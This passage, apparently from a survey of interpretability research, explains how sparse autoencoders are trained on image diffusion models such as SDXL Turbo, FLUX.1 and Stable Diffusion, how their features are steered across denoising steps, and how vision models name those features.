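In an early attempt, *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP image embeddings, which the diffusion model Kandinsky 2.2 takes as input to generate a matching picture. CLIP turns a whole picture into one vector of 1,280 numbers, so the SAE's features aren't tied to locations in the picture. The SAE had 163,840 features and was trained on 1.4 million embeddings. About 105,000 features were dead, and the 58,000 live ones included features for golden retrievers, pairs of things and image borders.

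The reconstruction explained 88% of the variance in the embeddings, but pictures generated from it looked worse than the originals. Daujotas therefore added the missing part back after each edit. If an edit changes the feature activations by $\Delta s$, the new embedding is

$$W_{\text{dec}}(s+\Delta s) + b_{\text{pre}} + (h-\hat h) = h + W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta s$$

The edit only adds decoder directions to the original embedding, so the reconstruction error doesn't affect the result. Surkov and colleagues later did the same inside SDXL Turbo, adding decoder directions directly to the activations.

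CLIP embeddings allow an unusually clean comparison between what a feature detects and how it changes a generated image. CLIP computes the embeddings from existing pictures, so a golden-retriever feature detects golden retrievers in those pictures, and Kandinsky then shows the feature's effect on generated images. Daujotas added each feature to the embedding of a standard template picture and generated an "icon" from the result. A human reviewer judged that 88% of 200 random icons clearly showed the intended change. Features for text or fine compression artefacts tended to leave the template almost unchanged, so some features detect a recognisable property without producing it. However, the icons used 7.5 times each feature's highest recorded activation, so they may not show what the feature contributes to an ordinary picture.

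A follow-up post, *Case Study: Interpreting, Manipulating and Controlling CLIP* (2024), used a more varied set of five million pictures and 81,920 features, of which 26% were dead. About 60 features were active per picture, and the explained variance was only 65%. The post attributes the drop from the first post's figure to the pictures. But as a commenter on the first post pointed out, explained variance also depends on how many features may be active at once, and the first post doesn't report that number.

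In *H-Space Sparse Autoencoders*, Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE inside the generator, at the U-Net bottleneck where Asyrp's smile direction was found. They report that changing one SAE feature at a single denoising step meaningfully changes the image. Asyrp edits over many steps, but a stronger edit can make up for using fewer steps, so the comparison doesn't show that SAE features are more effective.

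*CASL* (2026) also trains on the bottleneck and treats each position as a separate vector, so 64 pictures with $N$ positions per picture give $64N$ training examples. A single direction in the whole bottleneck map can turn a head, but an SAE trained this way would need different features at different positions to do the same.

### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that take in the prompt through cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on four of them: down.2.1 at the end of the down path, mid.0 in the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 at the start of the up path.

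They first chose these blocks by removing each block's contribution and judging the change in the pictures by eye. They later measured the same effect on 20 prompts. Removing up.0.1 changed the picture by an LPIPS distance of about 0.52, down.2.1 by 0.51, up.0.0 by 0.40 and mid.0 by 0.35. None of the other seven blocks that receive the prompt exceeded 0.28. Some of the convolutional blocks, which have no SAEs, had much larger effects, up to 0.85. The four SAEs therefore cover the most influential of the blocks that receive the prompt, but not everything in the U-Net that shapes the picture.

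A transformer block adds its output to a running sum, which later blocks read and extend. Surkov and colleagues trained on the block's own contribution at each position $(i,j)$:

$$\Delta D_{ij} = D^{\text{out}}_{ij} - D^{\text{in}}_{ij}$$

Each SAE is trained on what its block adds to the running sum, because the goal was to identify each block's role and the sum also contains the contributions of all earlier blocks. An inactive feature therefore shows only that the block isn't adding that content, which may already be in the running sum. For example, if an earlier block has already added everything later layers need to draw a dog, and up.0.0 adds nothing further about the dog, no dog feature in up.0.0's SAE will be active.

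SDXL Turbo generated the training pictures in a single step, one for each of 1.5 million prompts from LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written captions. All four blocks work on a 16 × 16 grid, so each picture supplied 256 vectors per block, and the full set supplied 384 million per block. Each block had its own SAE, which applied the same weights at every position. The usual dictionary had 5,120 features, four times the number of channels. Surkov and colleagues used TopK with the auxiliary loss and found no dead features.

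Features learned from one step also worked in multi-step generation. *SAeUron* (2025) instead trains on activations from every denoising step. When each block has its own dictionary, features are numbered separately, so feature 2301 in one block is unrelated to feature 2301 in another. *SharedSAE* (2026) avoids this by training one dictionary for all the attention blocks and denoising steps.

### Sparsity and dictionary size

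Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations:

$$1 - \frac{\sum\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\sum\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation vector. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 0. Surkov and colleagues obtained these percentages on 100 prompts:

| Features in dictionary | Active per position ($k$) | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
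| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 640 | 5 | 56.0 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 50.3 |
| 640 | 10 | 62.8 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| 640 | 20 | 69.9 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| 5,120 | 5 | 67.8 | 50.8 | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| 5,120 | 10 | 73.7 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| 5,120 | 20 | 78.8 | 66.5 | 70.6 | 74.2 |

At $k=10$, making the dictionary eight times larger raised explained variance by 7 to 12 percentage points. Increasing $k$ from 10 to 20 with the larger dictionary raised it by 5 to 8 points. Explained variance kept rising up to $k=160$, the highest value tested.

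They also replaced each block's update with its SAE reconstruction and generated the picture again. With 5,120 features and $k=10$, down.2.1 had the best reconstruction, but replacing its update changed the pictures most, by an LPIPS distance of 0.26. The distance was 0.16 for mid.0, where the SAE explained much less of the variance. Removing down.2.1's update altogether changed the pictures by about 0.51. So although the SAE explains almost three quarters of this block's variance, using its reconstruction still changes the pictures about half as much as removing the update. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different numbers of prompts. Small errors in an influential block can affect the picture more than large errors elsewhere, and the training loss doesn't account for this.

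Surkov and colleagues call the $k=160$ SAEs their best and use them for their editing benchmark, but their pictures of individual features come from earlier SAEs with $k=10$. A sum of 160 features per position reconstructs the activations more faithfully than a sum of ten but is harder to inspect. Evidence that a feature is easy to interpret in one SAE doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

### The roles of the blocks

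Surkov and colleagues hypothesize that down.2.1 sets the composition, up.0.0 adds local detail, and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style. They suggest that mid.0 carries some more abstract information but describe its role as unclear. SDXL users already knew down.2.1 as the "composition" block and up.0.1 as the "style" block. Removing down.2.1's update changed the size, orientation and framing of objects, while most colours and textures seemed to come from up.0.1.

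For a prompt about a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, the most active features in down.2.1 included one for the sloth's face and one for umbrellas and tents. Strongly subtracting the tent feature removed the tents. In up.0.0, the most active features marked suit buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw. Those in up.0.1 changed light and shadow or hair texture.

To see what a feature draws by itself, Surkov and colleagues ran the model with an empty prompt and replaced one block's whole update with a single feature at every position:

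$$D^{\text{out}}_{ij} = D^{\text{in}}_{ij} + \gamma\,k\,\mu_i f_i$$

Here the subscript on $\mu_i$ and $f_i$ numbers the feature, not the position. $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation when it is active, the factor $k$ makes up for the missing features, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Features from down.2.1 often produced recognisable objects, and those from up.0.1 produced patterns that filled the picture.

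The texture score is the CLIP similarity between such a picture and the word "texture". The colour score is calculated from ordinary pictures on which the feature is highly active. It measures how far the colours in the active regions lie from the feature's average colour, on a scale from 0 to 765. A lower score means more consistent colour. The table gives the average over features, with the standard deviation in brackets.

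| Block | Texture score | Colour score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| down.2.1 | 0.16 (0.02) | 86.2 (14.9) |
| mid.0 | 0.14 (0.01) | 84.7 (16.3) |
| up.0.0 | 0.18 (0.03) | 86.3 (16.5) |
| up.0.1 | 0.20 (0.02) | 73.8 (20.6) |
| Random pictures | 0.13 (0.02) | 90.7 (54.9) |

Both scores point to up.0.1, but neither is strong evidence on its own. Real photographs of textures scored only 0.18, less than the pictures from up.0.1, so flat, repetitive patterns probably raise the score. Features in up.0.0 also reached 0.18, although their empty-prompt pictures were abstract and had no visible connection to the pictures that activated them. Colour scores vary more within each block than between blocks, so many features in up.0.1 are no more consistent in colour than those elsewhere.

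The blocks differed more clearly in a third measurement, in which Surkov and colleagues strengthened each feature where it was already active and compared the pixel changes inside and outside those regions. At the highest strength, up.0.1 features changed the inside almost three times as much as the outside (98.9 against 34.7), compared with 128.9 against 105.6 for down.2.1. (The table's caption gives the regions in the opposite order, but according to the text, the inside changed more.) Features in up.0.1 therefore mostly change the area where they are active, while those in down.2.1 change much of the picture, which is expected if down.2.1 affects the layout.

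Some features in down.2.1 make a whole picture look like a cartoon or more evil, so "composition" is too narrow a label for the block. In the editing benchmark, the selection procedure rarely chose features from this block, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because adding its features by hand had strong effects.

The bottleneck block, mid.0, has features with clear patterns of activity but little visible effect. Some are active on the lower right part of faces, others on the left border of the main object. Linear classifiers recovered position from the activations entering each block with over 95% accuracy, so the network can represent such locations. The weak effects of mid.0 are consistent with the strong bottleneck edits on faces, because those edits changed the bottleneck activations themselves, whereas this SAE covers only what one transformer block adds to them. In SDXL Turbo, the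 bottleneck also has the same 16 × 16 grid as the blocks on either side.

A feature's effect can also be narrower than the pictures that activate it suggest. Feature 4977 in up.0.1 is highly active on pictures of tigers, including a mural of one. Adding it to a pirate's face gives the face a tiger's texture but doesn't replace the pirate. Surkov and colleagues call the feature "tiger texture", which describes this effect better than "tiger", the label that the active pictures alone might suggest.

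*Revelio* (Kim, 2025) used $k$-sparse autoencoders on several diffusion models and also found that different layers represent different kinds of content, such as coarse shape or colour, details of animal breeds, and camera angle. The order of the layers did not run simply from coarse to fine, and it varied with the architecture and training data, so the roles of SDXL Turbo's blocks may not carry over to other generators.

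### FLUX.1 and dictionaries made of data points

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter transformer generator. They mostly used layer 18 and the one-step version of the model, at 256 × 256 pixels. Unlike Surkov and colleagues, they trained the SAEs on the running sum.

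Their first SAEs explained over 60% of the variance, yet more than 99% of the features were dead, with or without the auxiliary loss. The activations in FLUX.1 vary greatly along a few dozen directions and very little along the rest. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1. Halving the squared error on the first reduces the total error by 50, while reconstructing the second perfectly reduces it by only 1, so nearly all the useful features represent the high-variance directions.

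Shabalin and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to below 30% by rotating the activations onto their principal components and scaling each component to the same variance before training. The generator did not change, so the features an SAE finds depend partly on how the researcher scales its input. Equal scaling also gives weight to directions that barely vary, whether or not they matter to the image.

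They compared these SAEs with inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which has no trained encoder. ITDA builds its dictionary $\mathcal{D}$ from actual activation vectors. It tries to rebuild each new vector $x$ from the entries it already has and adds $x$ to the dictionary if the error exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{D}_{t+1} = \mathcal{D}_t \cup \left\{x : \mathrm{MSE}\big(x,\hat x(\mathcal{D}_t)\big) > \tau\right\}$$

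Gradient pursuit computes $\hat x$ by repeatedly picking the dictionary entry that best matches the part of $x$ not yet reconstructed. Building a dictionary takes minutes, and a researcher can trace every entry to one position in one generated image. The same vector determines both when an ITDA feature is active and what it adds to the reconstruction, although whether the feature is active also depends on which other entries are available.

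ITDA generally reconstructed the activations of layer 18 better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size. Shabalin and colleagues compared interpretability using 64,000 features, with 64 active at a time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash received images with a feature's active regions painted blue and explained what they had in common. Gemini then judged, one at a time, whether other images fitted the explanation. The interpretability score is the accuracy of these judgments.

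The FLUX.1 test reported scores as histograms rather than as an average for each method. SAEs and ITDA had similar distributions. Neurons in the layer's feed-forward network generally scored lower, though a few scored extremely well. Surkov and colleagues likewise found SAE features more specific than neurons in SDXL Turbo. The FLUX.1 test left out inactive features, so it compares only each method's active features, not whole dictionaries.

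The scores were similar, but when Shabalin and colleagues looked at the features, they noticed that SAE features tended to mark objects such as hats and faces, while ITDA features tended to mark colours, textures or regions. Neither kind of feature has an advantage in the score, because "blue area" can be as accurate an explanation as "hat". The difference may arise because ITDA uses whole activation vectors, so an entry taken from a blue hat contains the colour and location along with the hat.

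Adding SAE features to the activations of FLUX.1 often had effects that matched the images on which the features were active, but only with a suitable prompt. An anime-style feature changed the image generated from the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect with "A person". The effects of door units in GANs depended on context in a similar way.

Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE with 12,288 features and $k=20$ on the update from layer 18 of FLUX.1. Adding a feature only at that layer required very large strengths, but small strengths worked when the feature was added at all 39 layers from there to the end. They suspect that the model's normalization layers interfere less when the addition is spread out. Adding the feature at all 39 layers is a practical way to edit, but it doesn't measure what the feature contributes at layer 18.

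### Feature splitting

The number of features in a dictionary affects what each feature means. In the CLIP follow-up, a picture of a cat could activate several cat features, each for a different nuance, while sparser SAEs had more general features. Researchers first saw this effect, called feature splitting, in language models, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, 2024) reproduced it in text embeddings. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* found that larger dictionaries also learn entirely new features, in addition to splitting old ones.

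Sparsity encourages an SAE to split features. Suppose every cat adds a vector $c$ of length 1 to the activations, and a tabby's stripes add another vector $p$ of length 1 at right angles to it. An SAE with one feature for $c$ and one for $p$ needs both to reconstruct $c+p$. If the dictionary has room, a third feature with direction $(c+p)/\sqrt{2}$ can reconstruct it alone with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. Under TopK, this lets another feature use one of the $k$ places. Under the ReLU penalty, it lowers the sum of activations from 2 to about 1.41.

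The general cat feature is now inactive on tabbies. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin (2024) calls this problem feature absorption and shows it in language-model SAEs, using features that should detect a word's first letter. Some that seemed to track a letter failed to activate on certain words starting with that letter, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

In the cat example, the pictures that activate the feature would suggest the description "cats other than tabbies", yet adding the feature might produce an ordinary cat. Setting the feature to zero while the model draws a tabby would do nothing, because it is already zero. The vector $c$ is still present in the activations, though, and the model may depend on it.

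SDXL Turbo's up.0.1 has separate features for leopard print, tiger texture and giraffe pattern. A dictionary of 640 features might have to cover all three with one animal-pattern feature, which would be active in a wider range of pictures and have a broader effect. The CLIP follow-up groups split features. For each picture, it clusters the directions of the active features, giving more weight to stronger activations, and edits each cluster as a unit. Because the clusters depend on what else is active, a stripe feature could be grouped with fur in one picture and with fabric in another.

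## How features change over the denoising steps

A GAN unit activates before any picture exists, so it can't be responding to one. In most diffusion models, a feature can respond to the picture, because after the first denoising step the network's input is a half-formed picture that earlier steps produced. A tree feature at step 20 of 50 may be active because a blurry tree is already there, and it may also help turn the blur into leaves.

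### Reading and rendering

Let $h_t$ be the activations of one layer at step $t$ and $c$ the prompt. With deterministic sampling,

$$h_t = f_t(x_t, c), \qquad x_{t-1} = g_t(x_t, h_t, c)$$

A feature's activation can depend on picture content in $x_t$, and changing the feature can change $x_{t-1}$. Both can be true in the same step. Adding a feature by hand at one step changes the input to the next step, which can activate the same feature later without further intervention.

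The noise level limits what a feature can detect. Suppose $\alpha_t$ is 0.01 and a large patch of sky has a clean value of 1. Each number in the patch is then 0.1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.995, so it's almost impossible to detect the sky from a single number. Averaging over 16 × 16 positions keeps the 0.1 and cuts the noise's standard deviation to about 0.06. A network can therefore detect large regions much earlier in denoising than small details such as a leaf.

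Rendering depends on the noise level in the opposite way. If an intervention shifts the noise estimate by $\delta$, the predicted clean image $P_t$ moves by

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\;\delta$$

At $\alpha_t = 0.01$ this is about ten times $\delta$, and at $\alpha_t = 0.99$ it is a tenth of $\delta$.

These formulas suggest how features should behave over a run. At the first step, the input contains no picture yet, so any match between a feature and the finished image must come from the prompt, the starting noise and what the model computes from them, as in a GAN. In the middle steps, features can both reflect what is already in the picture and affect what is added to it. Near the end, activations should match the picture closely, but changing them should have little effect on it.

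Later layers of a GAN, like those of a diffusion model, respond to information already present in their input. They receive activations that encode where the walls are, and the effect of the door units depended on this. But a diffusion model takes a picture as its input, so a researcher can replace that picture with a photograph and see which features become active.

One-step models are the closest to GANs because their only input besides the prompt is noise. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) writes its generator as $G(z,c) = z - \hat G(z,c,T)$, where $z$ is the noise, $c$ is the prompt, $T$ is always the noisiest timestep and $\hat G$ is the converted diffusion network. A conditional GAN generator has the same form. One-step models can also be trained like GANs, as in *ROAD* (2026), which turns SDXL into a one-step generator using only a GAN loss.

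However, the weights still come from a denoiser. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a one-step generator made by GAN training with 85.8% of a diffusion U-Net's parameters frozen. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) reports that learning to denoise at a single fixed noise level was enough preparation for one-step training. A one-step generator may therefore keep much of the denoiser's ability to process pictures, even though it receives only noise. When SDXL Turbo runs for four steps, its later steps receive a picture.

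### Recognising photographs

When the network runs on a noised photograph, any information in its activations about what the photograph shows must come from the photograph or from a caption supplied with it.

*Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) reports that linear classifiers trained on these activations can recognize images and are most accurate at an intermediate noise level. Heavy noise hides the object, which would explain the poor accuracy at high noise levels. But noise in the image can't be the whole explanation, because *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (2025) finds the same rise and fall when the network receives a clean image and only the timestep setting changes. At intermediate settings, the network keeps the structure that identifies the class and suppresses irrelevant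 detail, but at low-noise settings it has to preserve that detail too.

The activations also contain information about location. For zero-shot segmentation, which outlines objects without training on labelled outlines, *Unlocking Diffusion Hierarchies* (2026) compares the activations at a chosen pixel with those elsewhere in the image. For a pixel on a truck's tyre, the resulting map highlights the truck and a building behind it at high noise, and the individual wheels at low noise. The step at which this change happens differs from pixel to pixel. *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2026) uses the activations of a diffusion transformer to match equivalent points in different photographs. It tracks each patch over several timesteps because the order of the changes is also informative.

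A classifier trained on activations shows that they contain information, but not that the generator uses it. Adding noise to an image and then denoising it provides evidence of use. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that with a little noise, this process changed only local features. With an intermediate amount, the image's class changed suddenly, yet some low-level features of the old image reappeared in the new one. The model must have taken those features from the noised image and used them to generate an image of a different class.

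*Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* (Handke, Koulischer et al., 2025) measured when a noisy image gains the most information about its class. The rate of gain was highest in the intermediate stages and fell to zero in the final ones. The timing differed considerably between classes, so the same step may correspond to different stages of this process for different kinds of object.

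### Predicting the layout

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) compared SAE features from the beginning, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They ran the model for 50 steps on each of 200,000 prompts and saved what three transformer blocks added to the activations. One block was in the bottleneck, and the other two were the nearest on either side. They trained a separate SAE with 5,120 features for each combination of block, stage and run type (with or without the prompt).

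To label the features, the researchers generated pictures from another 40,000 prompts and used vision models to find and outline the objects in them. A feature received an object's name if its active region overlapped the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. Since a feature could have several names, the researchers summarised its meaning by averaging the names' Word2Vec vectors, which place related words close together.

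They then predicted the layout of 5,000 new pictures. For each position in the grid, they took the most active features and looked up their word vectors. To find a church, for example, they marked every position whose vector was close enough to the one for "church". They compared the marked region with the church in the finished picture.

At the first step, the bottleneck features predicted the outlines with an average IoU of about 0.26. The predicted clean image at that step showed nothing recognisable, so these features represent the layout before it is visible. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle of the run, but the masks continued to change in meaning. At the end, the church mask left out the doors and windows, probably because more specific features covered them by then.

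An IoU of 0.26 is far from a precise outline, and some of that overlap may reflect where things usually appear, such as a main subject in the centre. The run without a prompt also allowed a rough prediction at the first step, though a less accurate one than the run with a prompt. Its only inputs were noise and an empty prompt, so the prediction must have come from the starting noise or from where things usually appear.

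Features also became more specific over time. Tinaz and colleagues measured how closely the names attached to one feature agree, which they call cohesion, using the cosine distance from their average. They report that cohesion increased from 0.588 at the first step to 0.664 at the last, although by their definition a larger distance should mean less agreement. The average similarity between different features fell from 0.433 to 0.344, which is clearer evidence that features became more specific. The activations became harder to reconstruct. With 20 active features per position, the SAE for the bottleneck block explained 63.3% of the variance at the first step and 57.3% at the last.

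### Editing early, middle and late

To test whether the features affect the layout, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. Let $C$ be the set of features named after the object and $S$ the chosen quarter. They changed the block's contribution $\Delta_{ij}$ at each position to

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij} = \begin{cases}\Delta_{ij} + \beta\sum_{i'\in C} f_{i'} & \text{inside } S\\[2pt] \Delta_{ij} - \sum_{i'\in C} f_{i'} & \text{outside } S\end{cases}$$

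and scaled the strength $\beta$ to the size of the feature activations at that position. Outside the quarter, the formula subtracts a fixed amount of each feature, whatever its activation, so this isn't an exact ablation. For style, they added one feature at every position: a cartoon feature, one for sea and sand, or one for paintings.

They made these edits in the bottleneck block during the first 40% of the run, the next 40% or the last 20%. They used a segmentation model to check where each of ten kinds of object ended up, and an edit would succeed by chance 25% of the time. A style edit counted as successful if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the feature's names by any amount.

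| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Average CLIP gain | LPIPS change from style edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Early edits moved objects and often left the rest of the scene recognisable. Midway through denoising, the same kind of edit distorted the picture or changed what was already in the chosen quarter. In one picture, it turned a teacup into a book and left the large book in the scene where it was. Late edits altered only small details.

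However, Tinaz and colleagues used a strength $\beta$ of 4,000 for early layout edits, 400 for middle ones and 1,000 for late ones. The tenfold difference in strength could explain some of the difference between early and middle edits, although the distortions suggest that a stronger middle edit would have damaged the picture. Tinaz and colleagues think early edits need such a high strength because the skip connections and the run without the prompt bypass the edited block.

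Style edits worked best in the middle denoising steps. Features with style-related names rearranged the whole picture when added early, without giving it the style. In an earlier version of the study, Tinaz and colleagues noticed that each of these features imposed its own pattern of lines and edges. A "books" feature may respond early on to the shape of a book-like object. But the researchers chose the early and late style features by matching their names to the names of the middle ones, so poor matches could also explain some failures. The test for success is also lenient, since a random change would raise the CLIP score in about half of the pictures.

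Results from the late steps show why a feature's description needs to include the step. In the last step, a dog feature's activity can outline the dog accurately, but adding the feature elsewhere in the image doesn't produce a dog and changes fine texture at most. This doesn't prove that late features only respond to what is already in the image, because by then the sampler leaves little room for any change to the layout.

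Switching the prompt partway through a run can show when a concept stops affecting the picture, without using any features. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) does this with switches such as "person" to "old person". In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yeung and colleagues switched prompts after 9, 19, 29 or 39 of 50 steps and measured the LPIPS change in the edited region. The 90th percentiles of these changes were 0.63, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.04, so switching at step 39 had almost no effect.

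### Using one-step features in longer runs

Training a separate SAE for each step makes it hard to follow a feature across steps, because the dictionaries aren't aligned. Surkov and colleagues tested whether they could reuse the SAEs they had trained on one-step SDXL Turbo. They applied those with 160 active features per position to 100 pictures from four-step SDXL Turbo and 100 from ordinary SDXL with 20 steps. Explained variance remained high throughout both processes, although SDXL is a different model and has four times as many positions per picture.

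They also measured feature overlap, using the cosine similarity between the 5,120 feature activations at one step and those at the next. The overlap rose quickly and then stayed high for most of the run, so the same features tend to stay active once the picture has begun to form.

The SAEs' one-step training data contained no half-formed pictures, yet the directions they learned still account for much of the network's activity when it receives one. The network may therefore use many of the same directions to process a half-formed picture as it does to generate a picture from noise, but neither measurement shows that a feature keeps its meaning. High overlap between neighbouring steps is expected because their inputs are similar. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yeung and colleagues found that copying the activations from ten steps earlier explains 57% of the variance in the current ones.

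Interventions provide more direct evidence. Surkov and colleagues added features such as "tiger texture" to SDXL during different parts of a 25-step run. Adding them throughout changed the picture most, and starting later preserved more of the original. Features from up.0.1, the block associated with style, began to work later in the run than those from down.2.1, the block associated with composition. This matches the order of the two blocks within a single step. Features from the one-step version of FLUX.1 also worked in a 25-step version.

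Yeung and colleagues tested similar reuse in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by training a dictionary on the first timestep and using it to steer at every step. For edits with the same LPIPS distance from the original picture (0.25), this dictionary's CLIP gain was 0.25, compared with 0.34 for their own method, trained on the whole run. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so a dictionary from a single step may be good enough for steering.

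### TIDE

The average and typical size of activations change as the noise disappears, and a single dictionary for all steps has to handle these changes. Suppose a channel averages 0 at high noise and 5 at low noise, and a tree in the image raises it by 1 in both cases. An SAE with fixed offsets may use features to represent the rise of 5 as if it were image content. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem in PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer.

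TIDE adjusts the activations $x$ according to the timestep before encoding them:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\cdot\big(1+\text{scale}(t)\big) + \text{shift}(t)$$

The adjustment starts from the weights that the transformer uses to adapt its normalization layers to the timestep. A TopK encoder and a linear decoder then work as in an ordinary SAE. The training loss combines squared error with terms for the angle between the original and reconstructed vectors, smoothness between neighbouring steps, and sparsity. Huang and colleagues trained one SAE for each of the 28 layers, with 5% of the features active, compared with 0.2% in the SDXL Turbo SAEs with ten active features.

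The timestep adjustment produced a small measured gain. On validation data that differed from the training set, it lowered the mean squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity from 0.935 to 0.944. Another change, training on a random sixteenth of the positions in each picture, raised the cosine similarity to 0.962 without any timestep information, and combining the two gave 0.964. Huang and colleagues also report that the timestep adjustment made training converge much faster.

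The benefit may be larger elsewhere in a network. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses a similar adjustment for transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. Without the adjustment, the transcoders for the text part of the transformer had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

Huang and colleagues collected activations by adding noise to real photographs, so their features can reflect images that the model didn't generate. They found features for near and far parts of a scene, for shadows, for rococo buildings and for an eagle's beak. The network also received each photograph's caption, so an eagle feature could be responding partly to the word "eagle". The location of the beak is better evidence that the features respond to the image itself, because a caption seldom specifies it. They also found that the features change abruptly at the step where contours appear,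 which fits the progression from layout to detail.

TIDE gives each feature the same number and the same decoder direction at every step. It can record that a feature is active at both step 5 and step 45, but it cannot represent a change in what the feature contributes. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) therefore visualizes each feature separately at up to three of the steps where it is most often active.

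### Residualized temporal SAEs

Yeung and colleagues wanted features that span the whole run and show when new content appears. An SAE could be trained on the activations from all steps, concatenated into one vector, but most content persists once it has appeared. Suppose a cat adds 1 to some direction at the third of six recorded steps, and each later step keeps 90% of the previous step's value. The vector then contains (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73), and a feature that reconstructs this is spread over four steps, although only the third step introduced the cat.

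Their method, ReSAE, first removes what the previous step predicts. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they recorded what the attention layer in the bottleneck adds at six of the 50 steps, for 50,000 pictures. The procedure is:

1. Rescale each channel at each recorded step to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, giving $a_0,\dots,a_5$ at each position.
2. Fit a linear prediction of each $a_i$ from $a_{i-1}$, with a separate matrix $W_i$ and offset $b_i$ for every position.
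3. Keep $a_0$ and replace each later vector by its residual, $r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$.
4. Join $a_0, r_1,\dots,r_5$ into one vector of 7,680 numbers, rescale each part, and train one SAE on these vectors, with 3,840 features and an average of 50 active at a time.
5. Convert each decoder direction back into ordinary activations. If $u_i$ is its part for step $i$ after undoing the scaling from step 4, the contribution is $\phi_0 = u_0$ and then $\phi_i = W_i\phi_{i-1} + u_i$.

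In the cat example, the residuals are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), so a feature needs only one nonzero entry to describe the cat appearing. Step 5 restores the later values. Each feature therefore has a separate decoder direction for every recorded step.

Yeung and colleagues compared ReSAE with an SAE trained on the joined activations without removing the predictions. ReSAE explained more of the variance in the residuals (31% against 18%) but less of the variance in the activations themselves (47% against 58%), as the training objectives would lead us to expect. For 64% of ReSAE's features, at least three fifths of the change (in squared size) occurred in a single transition between recorded steps, compared with 4% for the other SAE. This measure favours ReSAE because it uses the same linear predictions as ReSAE. When change was measured as the plain difference between steps, the figures were 59%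 and 37%.

The prompt switches provide a more independent test because the researchers knew when each change began. They took the five features whose activations differed most between the switched and original runs and added up their time profiles. With ReSAE features, this gave the correct switch time out of four options in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25%, the chance rate, for the comparison SAE. When the new prompt was used from the start, the ReSAE features correctly placed the change at the first transition in 260 of 290 runs.

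Separate SAEs for each step can work better than ReSAE for identifying timing alone. A classifier using all the features identified the switch time with 63% accuracy from separate SAEs trained on the residuals, and 45% from ReSAE. But with separate SAEs, researchers have to match features between steps after training before they can follow one over time.

On a diffusion transformer, a classifier using five features identified which of three switch times had been used with 62% accuracy for ReSAE and 54% for a TIDE-style SAE. The total size of the change in the features predicted the switch time much better, with 90% accuracy for the TIDE-style SAE and about 85% for ReSAE. In this model, the amount of change in the activations evidently depended so strongly on the switch time that the task was a weak test of whether individual features record time.

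A ReSAE feature can have a clear time profile without a clear meaning. Yeung and colleagues examined eight features that act late in the run. One was most active on pictures of necklaces on display busts, but the pictures that most strongly activated each of the other seven had no object in common. A ReSAE feature's activation also covers the whole run, so nobody can compute it until the last step has finished. ReSAE offered no clear advantage in steering, since most differences from the other methods were within the margin of error.

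## Naming a feature

Yeung and colleagues examined eight features by eye, but doing this for a whole dictionary would take too long, so researchers usually have an AI model that can view images name the features. The model can base a name on images where the feature is active (an activation-based name) or on images generated with the feature switched on (an effect-based name). Researchers can compare the two names to check how closely a feature's activity matches its effect on generated images.

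### Names from activating images

Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, name features in down.2.1, the "composition" block of SDXL Turbo. For each feature, GPT-4o received:

1. Several images unrelated to the feature, for comparison.
2. Nine images in order of increasing activation, from 10% to 90% of the feature's maximum.
3. The images that activate the feature most strongly.
4. Copies of all the activating images, with a white mask over the regions where the feature is inactive.

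GPT-4o then reasoned in up to 400 words about what the activating images share and the unrelated ones lack, and named the feature in at most 15 words. The graded series helps because the strongest examples can be unrepresentative, as they were for the GAN unit that people called "sofa".

Some of the names are precise, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Spectator Seating in Sporting Venues". Others, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure", are so general that it's hard to think of a picture they wouldn't fit.

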